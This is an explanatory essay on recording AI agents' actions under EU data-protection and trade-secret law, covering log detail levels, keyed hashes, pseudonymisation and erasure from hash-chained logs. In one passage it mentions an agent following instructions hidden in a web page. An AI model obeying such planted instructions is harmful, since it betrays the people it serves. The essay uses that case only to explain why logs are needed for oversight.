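Under Article 4(8), a manufacturer can refuse to disclose a trade secret only in exceptional cases, after showing that disclosure is highly likely to cause serious economic damage despite all protective measures. It must also notify the national authority. Some governments call this burdensome and ask for wider grounds for refusal without automatic notification, according to a 1 June note from the Council of the EU, *Proposal for a Regulation amending Regulations (EU) 2016/1679, (EU) 2018/1724, (EU) 2018/1725* (2026).

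The Commission had already proposed a further ground in November 2025, which would let companies refuse where a secret could reach countries with weaker legal protection, and a June compromise among governments kept it, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Regulating Data* (2026). A business position paper on spcr.cz (2026), the website of the Czech industry confederation, went further and asked lawmakers to exclude trade secrets from the Data Act altogether. The Czech government, by contrast, warned the Council of the EU that making the exemptions widely applicable would undermine the Act's main principles.

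The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026. Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* reports that disclosure would happen only after the company and the user had taken all necessary confidentiality measures. Article 4(6) of the current Act already contains nearly the same condition, so the wider right to refuse is likely to matter more. According to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), Parliament should agree its own position in February 2027. The two institutions will then have to negotiate before any of this becomes law.

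### Whether secrecy claims block scrutiny

Article 78 of the AI Act limits authorities to requesting what is strictly necessary, but it does not entitle a company to refuse a valid request because the answer contains a secret. Critics argue that companies use secrecy to avoid scrutiny. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) goes too far, as a reading of the Act, when it says that a company can often obstruct access merely by asserting confidentiality and that Article 78 sets regulators a disproportionately high threshold.

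The criticism is more convincing as a description of what happens in practice. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not given CK a proper explanation, and she was still trying to enforce that decision when the Court of Justice ruled in February 2025. The company's secrecy claim was only one cause of the delay, since the Vienna authorities had also decided that the company had told her enough. But few people would pursue a dispute over a 10-euro phone contract for that long. Antunes (2025), in *Balancing access and trade secrets in automated credit-scoring*, argues for revising laws and practices that treat trade secrets as an automatic shield.

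Companies reply that they will record less if any log may end up with a competitor. Direct evidence for this is thin, but companies do have an incentive to record less, and Article 12 leaves most of them enough freedom to do so. The clinic could stop logging its agent's reasons for each offer without obviously breaking any rule. An investigator would then have no trade secret claim to contest, but the log would also not explain why the agent made each offer.

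That is a good reason to control who reads a log and how they use it, but a poor reason to withhold it from a regulator or judge who has a duty of confidentiality, particularly when only the company knows what the log contains. Requiring a separate reason for each secret field would make it harder to exaggerate claims of secrecy. The clinic could mark its price limit and bargaining rule as secret when the agent writes the entry, before anyone knows which entries will embarrass the clinic. If the clinic first claims secrecy after the seller sues, the claim deserves more suspicion.

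## Choosing what to record

Confidentiality rules protect a log only as long as the people who read it obey them. Leaving a field out of the log prevents it from leaking, but also prevents an investigator from recovering it. The GDPR's minimisation duty requires a deployer to weigh this trade-off for every field, and the deployer has several options between keeping the full text and keeping nothing.

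### Five levels of detail

The table lists the levels roughly from least to most revealing. A projection is a value that software computes from a field, keeping only what a rule needs, such as whether a payee is on an approved list.

| Level | What the clinic's log would hold | What an investigator could answer | What would stay open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event counts | Nine emails and six deposits on 14 September | Did the agent suddenly do far more than usual? | Which action went wrong? |
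| Metadata | 10:42, booking agent, request and deposit, succeeded | Did the agent open patient files just before it sent an email? | Did the email go to an outsider? |
| Projected fields | Outside recipient, approved payee, amount within the limit | Did the agent follow the payment rule? | Who received the money? |
| Hashed arguments | A fingerprint of the recipient, subject and amount | Is this copy of the request the one the agent sent? | What did the agent send, if nobody kept a copy? |
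| Full content | The prompt, reasoning, request and reply | Why did the agent choose this specialist? | Did the agent do anything that nobody recorded? |

The order is only rough. Even a bare count can identify a patient if the clinic made only one referral that day. A carefully made hash reveals less than a projection, but a careless one can reveal the whole value.

A deployer can also use several levels in one record. In the Medicare case, the Australians needed to know whether the model had opened patient records. They could probably have learned this from the names of the files it opened, without their contents, but they could not have learned it from a count of its commands.

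Full content is hardest to replace when the cause of an error is in the text. If an agent follows instructions hidden in a web page, an investigator has to read the page to understand what happened. A hash would let the investigator check whether a suspected page is the one the agent read, but would not help them find that page.

### What tracing software records by default

Many developers install tracing software and leave its settings alone, so they never choose a level for each field. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, has conventions for calls to language models and tools. Under the 2025 versions, traces held metadata by default, such as the model, the tool's name, the timing and any errors. Software that followed the conventions left out prompts, answers, standing instructions, tool arguments and tool results unless a developer switched them on.

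Vendors don't have to follow that default. In 2025 OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, recorded the inputs and outputs of models and tools unless the developer turned this off. A clinic that used both products could have had two very different logs of the same booking without anyone choosing that. Defaults also change between versions, so a deployer has to check those in the version it has installed.

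A single switch for recording all content is crude, because a developer who turns it on to investigate one failed payment also starts recording every patient's symptoms.

### Three tiers of fields

Oswal's system for checking and recording agents' actions allows a finer choice of what to record. Before an agent acts, it requests permission from a policy engine (software that applies the company's rules). The system then writes the decision to a signed, hash-chained ledger.

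Classifying whole actions as sensitive or harmless doesn't work, in Oswal's view, because one action mixes both kinds of data. A rule against emailing outsiders needs to know something about the recipient, but no rule in the company's set needs the subject line. The system therefore assigns each field of each type of action to one of three tiers:

- **Policy:** a rule may need the value, and it doesn't identify anyone. The value leaves the agent's environment unchanged. The size of an email is an example.
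- **Derived:** a rule needs something about the value, but the value itself identifies a person or record. Only a projection leaves.
- **Payload:** no rule has a legitimate use for the value. It stays in the agent's environment and contributes only to a hash.

An unclassified field counts as payload. If a developer forgets to classify a field, a rule about that field stops matching, which the operator can notice and repair. The opposite default would send out private data without any sign of an error. If a definition calls for a projection that the software doesn't have, the software withholds the field rather than substitute a similar projection.

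Oswal describes five projections:

| Projection | What leaves the agent's environment | What it still reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient's domain | "customer.com", from an address at that company | The recipient's organisation |
| Known payee | Yes or no | Whether the payee is on the approved list |
| Service host | The address of the outside service | Which service the agent used, and perhaps the patient's illness |
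| Route template | "/v1/patients/{id}/records", with the patient's identifier removed | The purpose of the request |
| Resource folder | "/data/patients/{id}/", without the file name | That the file concerns a patient |

The known-payee projection reveals the least because the rule depends only on a yes-or-no answer. The clinic could likewise record only that a deposit was "within the limit", which would hide both the 180-euro amount and the 250-euro limit. An auditor would then have to trust whoever computed the answer.

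Oswal tries to make faulty input block an action instead of exposing data. For example, a recipient address without an @ sign has no domain, so it cannot match a list of permitted domains. But if the company's rule listed only forbidden domains, the faulty address would match none of them, and the rule would not stop the email.

### Hashing before anything is removed

Oswal's main idea is about the order of two steps. In the worked example, an agent is about to email a person at customer.com. The email has a subject line containing patient number 778812 and the words "discharge summary", a 2,048-byte body, and two attachments.

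1. Software in the agent's environment puts the full parameters into a standard format, so that the same data always produces the same bytes, and computes h = SHA-256(parameters).
2. The software applies the tiers. What leaves is the domain, the size of the body and the number of attachments. (Counting attachments is a further projection, beyond the five.)
3. The software also sends a hash of the tier table it used. The server compares this with the table it expected, which exposes an outdated or altered copy.
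4. The policy engine decides on the basis of the three remaining values.
5. The ledger stores the type of action, the decision, the rule that applied and both hashes.

The software computes h from the original parameters, before removing any fields, so a company can reclassify the subject line and all its old entries remain valid. Oswal was therefore able to add the tiers to a ledger that was already in use. If the software computed h after removing fields, every change to the tiers would change what h covered, and anyone checking a two-year-old entry would need to know which table was in force when it was recorded.

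An auditor can check the hash h only against a copy of the parameters, so someone must have kept one. The clinic's sent-mail folder already contains the email to the oncologist, so the log could store a hash to verify that email instead of a second copy of the patient's symptoms.

The "full parameters" hashed in the example include the size of the email's body but not its text, so no one could use h to settle a dispute about what the email said. A clinic that expected such disputes would need to add the body, or a hash of it, to the parameters.

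### How much the tiers remove

Oswal applied the tiers to 19 fields across five types of action. Eleven fields leave unchanged, six leave only as projections, and two, the email subject and the payment memo, never leave. The eight fields (42%) that never leave in raw form include the identifying ones, such as the recipient's address and the payee.

These figures describe the company's own reference set of rules, as Oswal acknowledges, and the system runs only in a few private pilots. Another organisation could easily get a worse result. A hospital might want a rule that blocks emails with a patient's name in the subject line. Under this design, either the subject line would have to leave unchanged or someone would have to write a projection that detects names. The tiers also cannot depend on context, so a field that is sensitive only when the email goes to an outsider must be classed the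 same way for every email.

The tiers would work fairly well for the clinic's eight fields. The subject, body and memo would be payload, and the recipient would be reduced to a domain. The time, agent, tool and amount would remain, along with the name of the oncologist's practice if it has its own domain.

### The patient number that survived

An early version of the folder projection had only to replace identifiers in file paths, and it missed one in a sample file. It replaced any part of the path that was a string of digits or matched one of two common formats for computer-generated codes. The file name "patient-record-778812" mixed words and digits, so it matched none of these patterns and the projection returned it unchanged.

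A test caught the mistake because it searched the entire output for the number. A test that checked only whether the raw value had ended up in the wrong field would have missed it, because the number appeared where a correct projection belonged.

Oswal fixed the projection by dropping the last part of the path. As a result, the company can no longer write rules about file types, such as one that lets an agent read only spreadsheets in a folder. Oswal advises discarding a whole component instead of trying to clean it, because cleaning requires a list of every form an identifier can take.

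The repaired system doesn't follow that advice everywhere. The route template still searches for patterns, so a username that looks like an ordinary word passes through, and a folder named after a patient presumably would too. Software that deletes names from the body of an email has the same weakness on a larger scale.

### Changing the tiers

A company can record too much even though the policy engine refuses any action that no rule permits. If an administrator moves the subject line from payload to policy, the system sends out the text of every subject line from the next email onward. This raises no alarm because no rule has changed and the engine refuses nothing.

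The risk grew when Oswal's company let administrators edit the tiers from a console, because a customer's developers previously had to review and release such a change. Customers can guard against this by setting a limit in the agent's own environment. The server can then reduce what leaves that environment but not exceed the limit. The limit is off by default, and Oswal has no evidence of how often customers turn it on. A clinic probably should turn it on, because its developers would then have to approve any disclosure beyond the limit.

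### Trusting the agent's side

Only the agent's environment has the raw parameters, so only software there can compute h. If that software is faulty or malicious, the ledger permanently records a fingerprint of something the agent didn't do. The server cannot detect this because the design deliberately withholds the parameters from it.

Oswal wants each fact in the ledger to come from a party that cannot lie about it without being detected. The server therefore describes which fields existed and rejects any request in which the agent's side tries to do so. No such party exists for the hash h. Oswal acknowledges and accepts this gap, arguing that a credential ties each hash to a particular program, that customers can recompute hashes from their own copies, and that a customer who forged one would be falsifying evidence about itself.

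The last reason is weak where the customer is at fault. If the clinic's agent overpaid, the clinic would benefit from a hash of a smaller payment. Oswal's system mainly protects against an operator who alters the ledger afterwards. An entry that was false from the start needs a different remedy, such as comparing it with the booking service's record. A zero-knowledge proof could show that the projections came from the hashed data, but not that the hashed data matched the email that was sent.

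### Guessing what a hash contains

Because h contains no secret value, guessing works on it just as it does on a plain hash of the clinic's deposit. A ten-digit phone number has ten billion possible values. A machine that tests a billion hashes a second can try them all in 10 seconds, and finds the right one after 5 seconds on average.

The attacker often needs far fewer guesses. An employee with a list of the clinic's 2,000 patients can hash every number on it in two millionths of a second.

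Hashing several fields together helps because the guesser has to get all of them right at once, but fields the guesser already knows add no protection. Suppose the email in Oswal's example had no attachments, and a colleague knew the recipient, the size and the usual wording of the subject. The only unknown would be a six-digit patient number, and the colleague could test all million possibilities in a millisecond. With the two attachments, the colleague would also need their fingerprints, which would be practically impossible to guess without the files.

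Slower hash functions, which programmers use for passwords, make guessing take longer but don't prevent it. If each test took a tenth of a second, one processor would need about 32 years to try every phone number, and 10,000 processors would need a little over a day. Testing only the 2,000 numbers on the patient list would take one processor less than four minutes.

Storing a random value openly beside the hash doesn't stop the attack either, because anyone who can read the value can include it in each guess. It does prevent an attacker from preparing one table of hashes for many logs.

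### Adding a secret to the hash

The random value has to be secret. Zhu and Chang (2026), in *CLAIMRECEIPT*, use this method for experiments in which AI agents buy and sell. Checking the results requires each buyer's private valuations, including the highest price the buyer would pay, and such figures are easy to guess. The published record therefore contains only a commitment:

c = HMAC-SHA256ₙ(tag ‖ length of x ‖ x)

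Here x is the private data and n is a fresh, random 32-byte secret. HMAC is a standard way to combine a secret key with a hash function. The tag identifies what kind of data x is, and the length marks where x ends, so nobody can later present the same bytes as something else.

Someone who guesses the phone number correctly can no longer confirm the guess, because the result also depends on n, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible values. The opening consists of x and n.

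Each commitment needs its own secret. If the clinic used one secret for its whole log, the same phone number would always produce the same commitment. An outsider could then collect every entry about one patient, and a thief who obtained the secret could go back to guessing all the numbers.

Each field also needs its own secret if the clinic wants to reveal fields separately. With a single commitment to the whole record, the clinic would have to show the patient's name to prove the deposit. Eight secrets add only 256 bytes per record.

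In *Mandato*, Racioppi (2026) plans a similar log for a program that checks each of an agent's tool calls against signed permissions. The log would store commitments in place of sensitive arguments, so that a company could disclose the arguments later without keeping personal data in bulk. Those commitments would need fresh secrets for the same reason. The program is still under construction, and Racioppi reports no measurements.

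### What the secrets cost

Zhu and Chang measured their system on 30 simulated transactions. Each transaction needed 9.9 kilobytes of records: a 2.64-kilobyte public receipt, a 6.21-kilobyte encrypted envelope and a 1.05-kilobyte signed ticket that the system had issued beforehand. Creating them took 0.43 milliseconds, about 0.02% of the time the language model needed for the transaction. At that size, an agent taking 1,000 actions a day would produce around 3.6 gigabytes of records a year, which is cheap to store.

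Looking after the secrets is harder. If the clinic loses one, it can no longer prove what the commitment contained, even if it still has the email. If somebody steals one, the phone number it protected can be guessed again. The clinic therefore has to keep each secret safe for as long as a dispute is possible.

Zhu and Chang also keep the private data, storing it with its secret in the encrypted envelope, which an auditor can open with a separate key. In their test, one operator held every key, including the auditor's. They acknowledge that a real deployment would need independent key holders and rules on who may open envelopes and when to delete them. Without these, clinic staff who could read patients' data in an unencrypted log could still read it in the encrypted one.

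In the test, the verifying software could also confirm, using only the public receipts and with the envelopes closed, that all 30 transactions were accounted for and that both groups of agents had followed the same protocol. It could not confirm any claims about profits, prices or whether the agents' restrictions had worked. The researchers had predicted this outcome in writing beforehand. For the clinic, it would mean that an outsider could count bookings but would need an envelope opened to settle an argument about a deposit.

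When Zhu and Chang removed the final receipt of one transaction, the software reported that coverage was inconclusive. It could detect the gap because they had signed a list of all 30 transactions before starting. A clinic cannot list next month's bookings in advance, so its agent would have to get a numbered ticket before each action. Even then, the software would not detect an action that bypassed the ticket system.

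### When a pseudonymised log is still personal data

A clinic that deploys an agent may want to recognise the same patient in several log entries without storing the name. It can use a file number or a keyed hash whose secret key stays the same. With either pseudonym, the log is still personal data when the clinic holds it.

The legal position of other readers is less clear. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) published draft guidelines on pseudonymisation in January 2025. They treat pseudonymised data as personal if someone is reasonably likely to be able to combine it with the identifying information, even when a different organisation holds that information. The board was still updating the guidelines in early 2026, according to Mondaq's *Europe Recalibrates* (2026).

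In September 2025 the Court of Justice took a more relative view in *EDPS v SRB* (C-413/23 P). The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. It gave some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with a code in place of each name, and kept the list linking codes to people. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, objected that the agency had not told the commenters about Deloitte.

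The Court held that such data need not be personal for a recipient who has no realistic and lawful means of identifying people. But National Law Review's *Towards a Contextual Concept of Personal Data Under the GDPR* (2026) explains that the duty to inform people depends on the position of the organisation that collects the data, when it collects it. The clinic would therefore have to tell patients that an auditor may receive its log, even if the auditor could not identify any of them.

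An independent auditor who sees only codes, dates and amounts might not be handling personal data, provided those details don't identify anyone. The same details would identify someone to the booking service, because it could match the time and the 180 euros with a name in its own records.

A storage company that keeps the log on the clinic's instructions gets no such exemption under the EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation of July 2026. According to Mondaq's *Privacy Corner* (2026), the data is assessed from the clinic's point of view, so it is personal for the contractor too. *Privacy Corner* finds this hard to follow, since identical data would fall outside the GDPR if an independent company held it. But the rule prevents the clinic from escaping its duties by storing the log elsewhere.

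### The proposed change to the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding the relative view to the GDPR's definition of personal data. Information about a person would not be personal data for an organisation that could not identify that person by means it was reasonably likely to use, even if a later recipient could.

The EDPB and the EDPS objected in February 2026 that this went further than the judgment. They noted that the Court had said data can become personal when its holder makes it available to someone who can identify people. According to the National Law Review, the two bodies read the judgment too broadly. Their concern is realistic for agent logs, because a log from which an auditor can't identify patients could identify them once the auditor passed it to the booking service.

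The Council's position of 21 October 2026 leaves the definition as it is. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that governments had opposed the Commission's change since February. According to Lewis Silkin, they instead propose a separate provision, Article 25a, on when pseudonymised data counts as personal. An earlier Council draft, where the provision was numbered Article 29a, would have moved existing explanations of identifiability from the GDPR's preamble into its binding text. It would also have asked the EDPB for an opinion on when pseudonymisation effectively prevents others from identifying people.

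The wording of the definition stays the same, but a new article on how to apply it could still change which data it covers. Much would depend on the EDPB's guidance. Max Schrems's privacy organisation, noyb, argues that governments are narrowing the definition and that user IDs and IP addresses would regularly fall outside the GDPR, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* also describes the definition as unchanged only on the surface.

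Until Parliament and the Council agree on a text, the present GDPR and the 2025 judgment apply. The reform would change little for the clinic's own copy of the log, since the clinic would count as able to identify its patients under any of these versions. It would mainly affect the auditors, researchers and AI companies that might receive a copy.

### What metadata and linked pseudonyms reveal over time

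Pseudonyms protect people less as entries accumulate. For example, the address where a phone stays every night and the office where it spends the day are usually enough to identify its owner. Reporters from netzpolitik.org and the German broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk found data brokers offering pseudonymised location data from online advertising. According to *Bundesregierung sägt am Datenschutz*, the data made it very easy to identify people, including senior officials of the European Commission.

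An agent's log can have the same effect with fewer details. Suppose the clinic has 2,000 patients, and each has a 1% chance of a booking on any given day, independently of the others. A neighbour knows that one patient had bookings on three particular days. The expected number of other patients with bookings is about 20 on the first day, 2,000 × 0.01² = 0.2 on both of the first two days, and 0.002 on all three. If the log uses the same pseudonym throughout, the neighbour can almost certainly use the three dates to find the patient's code, and then use the code to find every other entry about them.

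A new pseudonym for each appointment would prevent this. The neighbour would find about 20 candidates on each day and could not tell which candidates on different days were the same person. But an auditor could not tell either, and so would not notice if an agent had charged one patient's deposit three times under three pseudonyms. The clinic could keep a list in its medical files showing which pseudonyms belong to the same patient, and use it only to investigate a specific complaint.

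Projections can also reveal more as they accumulate. If the clinic sends the same standard letter before every course of chemotherapy, the letter may always be about the same size, so a reader who knows that size can pick out those patients even though the log contains none of the text. Oswal lets the size through unchanged because the size alone identifies nobody. The tier table also reveals what an organisation considers sensitive.

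Making the metadata coarser reduces these leaks. The clinic could record the date without the minute, or round the size of each email up to the next ten kilobytes. Numbering the entries would preserve the order of the agent's actions. But without the minute, an auditor could not use the time to match a deposit to the booking service's log. The auditor would need the booking reference, which identifies the patient in the service's records.

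## Deleting personal data from a log that cannot be changed

An agent log with coarse times and changing pseudonyms is still personal data when the clinic holds it, so a patient can ask the clinic to erase their entries. The clinic could delete the rows from an ordinary database, but an append-only log is designed to expose deletions so that a dishonest custodian can't remove entries unnoticed. The clinic needs a log that lets it erase a patient's data and still lets an auditor tell erasure from tampering.

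### Article 17 and its exceptions

Article 17 of the GDPR entitles people to have their personal data erased "without undue delay", but only on certain grounds. The EDPB's *2025 Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2026) lists six, including withdrawn consent, a successful objection and unlawful processing. The most relevant to agent logs is that the organisation no longer needs the data for its purpose.

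Two of the five exceptions matter most for logs. An organisation may refuse to erase data that EU or national law requires it to keep, such as the logs covered by the AI Act's six-month minimum. It may also keep data it needs to establish, exercise or defend legal claims.

Both exceptions cover only the data that the obligation or claim requires. A duty to keep a log for six months doesn't justify keeping a name that the log didn't need, and the mere possibility of a lawsuit is a poor reason to keep every prompt. National authorities found that some of the 764 organisations in the EDPB's survey applied the exceptions automatically, without examining the individual request.

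The organisation normally has one month to respond and can take up to two more if it tells the person. While it decides, it can restrict the data under Article 18, which means storing it but hardly using it. It must also delete data whose purpose has ended, even if nobody asks, so the log must allow for routine expiry as well as individual requests.

### Removing one of three linked entries

Suppose the clinic's hash chain has three entries. The first records the agent opening a patient's file, the second records it emailing the oncologist and paying the deposit, and the third records it sending another patient a reminder.

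h₁ = H(record₁ ‖ h₀)

h₂ = H(record₂ ‖ h₁)

h₃ = H(record₃ ‖ h₂)

Here h₀ is a fixed starting value, and an outsider keeps a copy of h₃. The first patient asks the clinic to erase the email. If the clinic removes record₂ and its hash, an auditor has only h₁ to combine with record₃, and the result does not match h₃. If the clinic blanks out the patient's name, the altered record no longer produces h₂. The clinic could recompute h₂ and h₃, but the new h₃ would differ from the outsider's copy.

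The clinic could instead delete record₂ and keep h₂. The reminder would still verify, but the auditor could not tell whether the clinic had erased a name or the evidence of an overpayment. The hash might also reveal the name, because a colleague who knew the rest of the record could insert each name on the patient list and hash the record with h₁ until one result matched h₂.

Another option is to accept the break in the hash chain and document it. A blockchain is a hash-chained log that many computers copy and jointly extend. The AEPD has built a proof of concept that implements the right to erasure on a widely used kind of blockchain and manages the resulting inconsistencies under agreed policies. Auditors then have to rely on those policies and the people who apply them, as well as on the hashes.

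### Keeping the content outside the chain

A cleaner solution is to keep personal data out of the chain. The clinic stores the email in an ordinary database and puts only a commitment to it in the log. To erase the email, the clinic deletes the text and the secret random value used to make the commitment. Every hash in the chain still verifies because it was computed from the commitment rather than directly from the text.

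The log keeps the commitment and any metadata the clinic wrote beside it, such as the time, tool and amount. A reader can still see that the agent did something at 10:42, but nobody can prove what the email said. The clinic could exploit this by deleting an embarrassing email and calling it erasure, so the log should also record who authorised each deletion and on what ground. That entry should refer to the deleted record by number, because naming the patient who requested the erasure would put personal data back in the log.

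### Destroying the key

Crypto-erasure makes encrypted data unreadable by destroying its key. The clinic encrypts the content of each entry before adding it to the log, and stores the keys elsewhere. The hash chain covers the encrypted text, which does not change when the clinic destroys a key, so every hash still verifies.

The method works on copies that the clinic cannot easily edit, such as backups. What it erases depends on how the clinic assigns its keys. With one key for the whole log, erasing one patient's data would erase everyone's. Separate keys for 2,000 patients would take up only 64 kilobytes, but each entry would need a label showing which key opens it, and that label would be a permanent pseudonym for the patient. Destroying a patient's key would also destroy the content of a booking still in dispute. A separate key for each field of each entry avoids both problems, though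 the clinic then has many more keys to protect.

Destroying the key leaves the encrypted text in the log, and this usually still reveals the approximate length of the original. If the chain also contains a plain hash of the original text, anyone with access to that hash can still test guesses against it.

### How aiAuthZ clears its records

*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a working system that combines encryption with hashes of the content. The system is a gateway, a program on a separate machine that checks an agent's tool calls before they run. It adds a row to its log for every decision and every attempt to verify a user's identity.

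Each row contains a sequence number, the previous row's hash and its own hash. The gateway encrypts messages, tool arguments and results under a master key and stores them in separate columns. The row's hash covers the decision and digests (hashes) of the content, but not the encrypted content.

When a row passes its retention date, a cleaning program empties the encrypted columns and marks the row as redacted. It never deletes the row, and it records what it did in a new chain entry. An auditor who recomputes the chain gets the same hashes as before, because the emptied columns never contributed to them. If the clinic used aiAuthZ and emptied a payment's encrypted columns early to hide a mistake, the chain would show that it had erased something and roughly when.

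Kodathala calls this crypto-erasure, but the process as described deletes the encrypted data and keeps the master key. If last month's backup still contains the encrypted email, anyone with the master key can read it. Destroying that key would protect the backup but also make every other record unreadable. Separate keys would solve this, because one could be destroyed without affecting records encrypted with the others.

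The digests are another weakness. Kodathala describes the digest of a user's message as a SHA-256 hash and mentions no secret random value. If tool arguments are hashed without one, someone with the patient list could recover a name after the gateway cleared it.

Personal data can also enter the chain through the reasons the gateway records for its decisions. When it blocks access to a file, the reason can include the file's path. If the clinic named a folder after a patient, clearing the encrypted columns would leave the name in the log. The path would need the same protection as the tool's other arguments.

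The gateway also cannot withdraw the receipts it issues. For each message it accepts, it produces a QR code containing identifiers for the user and the message, and a hash of the content. Kodathala designed these receipts to survive screenshots and forwarding, and they passed 94% of checks after such handling. That makes them useful evidence, but the clinic could not erase a copy on somebody else's phone.

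As with any hash chain, an outsider also has to keep a recent hash.

### Chameleon hashes

A chameleon hash lets the holder of a secret, called the trapdoor, change a record without changing its hash. *A Systematic Literature Review of the Tension between the GDPR and Public Blockchain Systems* (2022) traces their use in editable, or "redactable", blockchains to a 2017 proposal by Ateniese and colleagues. A simple version is:

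CH(m, r) = gᵐ · hʳ mod p, where h = gˣ

Here m is the record written as a number, r is a random number stored beside it, and p is a large prime. Everyone knows g and h, but only the key holder knows the trapdoor x. Since h = gˣ, the result equals g raised to the power m + x·r. Anyone who knows x can change m and choose a new r that keeps m + x·r the same.

As a small example, suppose the powers repeat after 11, so only the remainder after dividing by 11 matters. Let x = 3, m = 5 and r = 4. Then m + x·r is 17, which leaves a remainder of 6. To replace the record with m = 9, the key holder sets r = 10. The sum is now 39, which also leaves a remainder of 6, so the hash is the same.

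In this simple version, an auditor who kept the old record and its r can subtract one equation from the other to calculate x, and could then rewrite records too. In the example, 5 + 4x and 9 + 10x must leave the same remainder, and x = 3 is the only solution between 0 and 10. Practical designs use more complicated functions that prevent this.

*Redacting Transactions from Execute-Order-Validate Blockchains* (2021) objects that anyone who knows a chameleon hash's secret key, or trapdoor, can rewrite history alone, even if the hash is secure. If the clinic held the trapdoor, it could change the deposit from 180 to 150 euros as easily as it erased a name, and an outside copy of the latest hash would not expose the change.

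Splitting the trapdoor among several parties or limiting its use would help. The 2017 scheme edits whole blocks of transactions at once, according to *Efficient and Fine-grained Redactable Blockchain Supporting Accountability and Updating Policies* (2022). In a later scheme by Derler and colleagues, the owner of a transaction encrypts its trapdoor so that only people who meet a chosen policy can use it. A clinic could let its data protection officer edit patient details but not payments. Someone would still have to check that the officer had only erased data, not invented any.

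Old copies are harder to deal with. *GDPR-Compliant Use of Blockchain for Secure Usage Logs* (2021) points out that each edit to a blockchain is sent to all participating computers, and any of them can copy the original entry before applying the edit. An auditor who already has the clinic's log could also keep the original entry. A chameleon hash is a poor choice for a log whose main purpose is to hold its custodian to account, because it weakens the evidence and still can't guarantee deletion.

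### Dropping old segments

The clinic could also divide its log by month and delete each month as a whole. At the end of September, it would write a checkpoint containing the month's final hash and the number of entries. An auditor would check the entries and sign the checkpoint. October's first entry would link to that final hash, so the clinic could later delete all of September's entries and still verify the log from October onwards.

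*Redacting Transactions from Execute-Order-Validate Blockchains* describes a similar method for blockchains, in which participants agree on a snapshot and then erase the older files or keep them for outside audits. The method removes metadata as well as content, whereas emptying columns or destroying keys leaves the metadata. Someone testing a guess about one patient against the final hash would also have to guess all the other missing records.

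But the clinic cannot use it to answer one patient's request mid-month, and one disputed payment could delay the deletion of hundreds of unrelated entries. If the checkpoint also contains the root of a Merkle tree, the clinic can save the disputed entry before deleting the rest. For a month with 1,000 entries, the clinic would need to keep that entry and about 10 hashes. Those hashes should come from commitments, because one belongs to a neighbouring record that the clinic is supposed to have erased.

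After the deletion, nobody can recheck the auditor's work. If the auditor missed an altered payment in September, the signed checkpoint would preserve that mistake.

### French and EU guidance on immutable ledgers

Data protection authorities have discussed these methods mostly in connection with blockchains. *Blockchain and the GDPR* (October 2018), early guidance from France's authority, the CNIL, advises against storing readable personal data on a blockchain. It says that commitments, keyed hashes and encryption can bring an organisation closer to compliance, though their effects are not "strictly identical" to those of erasure.

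According to Bloomberg Law's *French Guidance Takes First Steps Applying GDPR to Blockchain*, the CNIL accepts in its full guidance that making data almost inaccessible approximates the effects of erasure. The CNIL also says that cryptographic commitments can stop being personal data once the organisation destroys the secret value used to create them.

The EDPB published draft guidelines in April 2025 and adopted the final version on 7 July 2026. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) treat the methods differently:

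| What stays on the ledger | Before the secret is destroyed | After the secret is destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted data | Personal data | Unreadable unless someone copied the key or later breaks the cipher |
| Hash made with a secret key or random value | Personal data | Should no longer link to the original, with similar caveats |
| Perfectly hiding commitment | Protects the hidden data, which the organisation stores elsewhere | Useless for recovering or recognising the original, once that is deleted too |

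Under the guidelines, a hash without a secret is generally inadequate for personal data on a public blockchain. The guidelines also advise against putting even encrypted or properly hashed personal data on a blockchain, because organisations often struggle to honour erasure requests. An organisation can't use the technical impossibility of deletion as an excuse.

A commitment is "perfectly hiding" if even someone with unlimited computing power could not learn anything from it about which record the clinic had committed to. The chameleon formula gives such a commitment if nobody knows x, because for every possible record m, some r produces the same result. The commitment H(r ‖ m) is not quite perfectly hiding, because someone with unlimited computing power could try every r and rule out some records. With a 256-bit r, no realistic attacker could do that.

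An EDPB (2025) summary of the draft was more categorical. It said that once the data stored elsewhere is deleted, the proof left on the blockchain "can't be used to identify anyone". That is too simple for a plain hash of a phone number, which could still identify someone. In its report on the consultation, the EDPB (2026) declined to recognise particular cryptographic methods as fully compliant.

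The guidelines apply only partly to the clinic. The EDPB says part of the text does not cover blockchains that a single organisation controls for its own use, although it says the same protective measures could be useful there. The CNIL treats such private chains as ordinary databases. The clinic has less excuse for failing to erase data because it can delete its own files without needing thousands of other computers to make the same change.

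### Whether crypto-erasure counts as erasure

Bitkom (2025), Germany's digital industry association, asked the EDPB to state that organisations can fulfil the right to erasure by destroying decryption keys. A good argument for this is that the patient is protected in practice if nobody can read the data. Ordinary deletion is also imperfect, since it often removes only the computer's reference to a file and leaves the contents on the disk until something overwrites them.

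The final guidelines require organisations to make the remaining data effectively anonymous, and don't include the general rule Bitkom wanted. Whether the data is effectively anonymous depends on the facts of each case. Three facts could defeat the clinic's claim that it has erased the data.

Backups may contain the key. If the clinic destroys a key on Monday and restores its key store from Sunday's backup on Tuesday, the patient's data becomes readable again. Half of the authorities that responded in the EDPB's 2025 review raised concerns about erasure in backups, and many organisations had no specific procedure for it. The EDPB suggests recording erasure requests and reapplying them to any system restored from a backup. The clinic could also delete backups of its keys after 30 days and keep backups of the encrypted log longer.

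An employee may have exported a copy of the key, or an auditor may have received one for an earlier dispute. The clinic can prove that it ran a deletion command, but it cannot prove that every copy is gone. Special hardware that uses keys without releasing them reduces this risk. But if the clinic has no backup of the hardware, a fault could destroy evidence that it still needs.

The cipher may also fail later. The EDPB warns that data kept indefinitely on a ledger will eventually outlast even the best current encryption. It tells organisations to reassess this risk periodically in light of technical advances, such as quantum computers powerful enough to break ciphers. A test result can remain sensitive for the rest of a patient's life, so encryption that lasts 20 years may not be enough.

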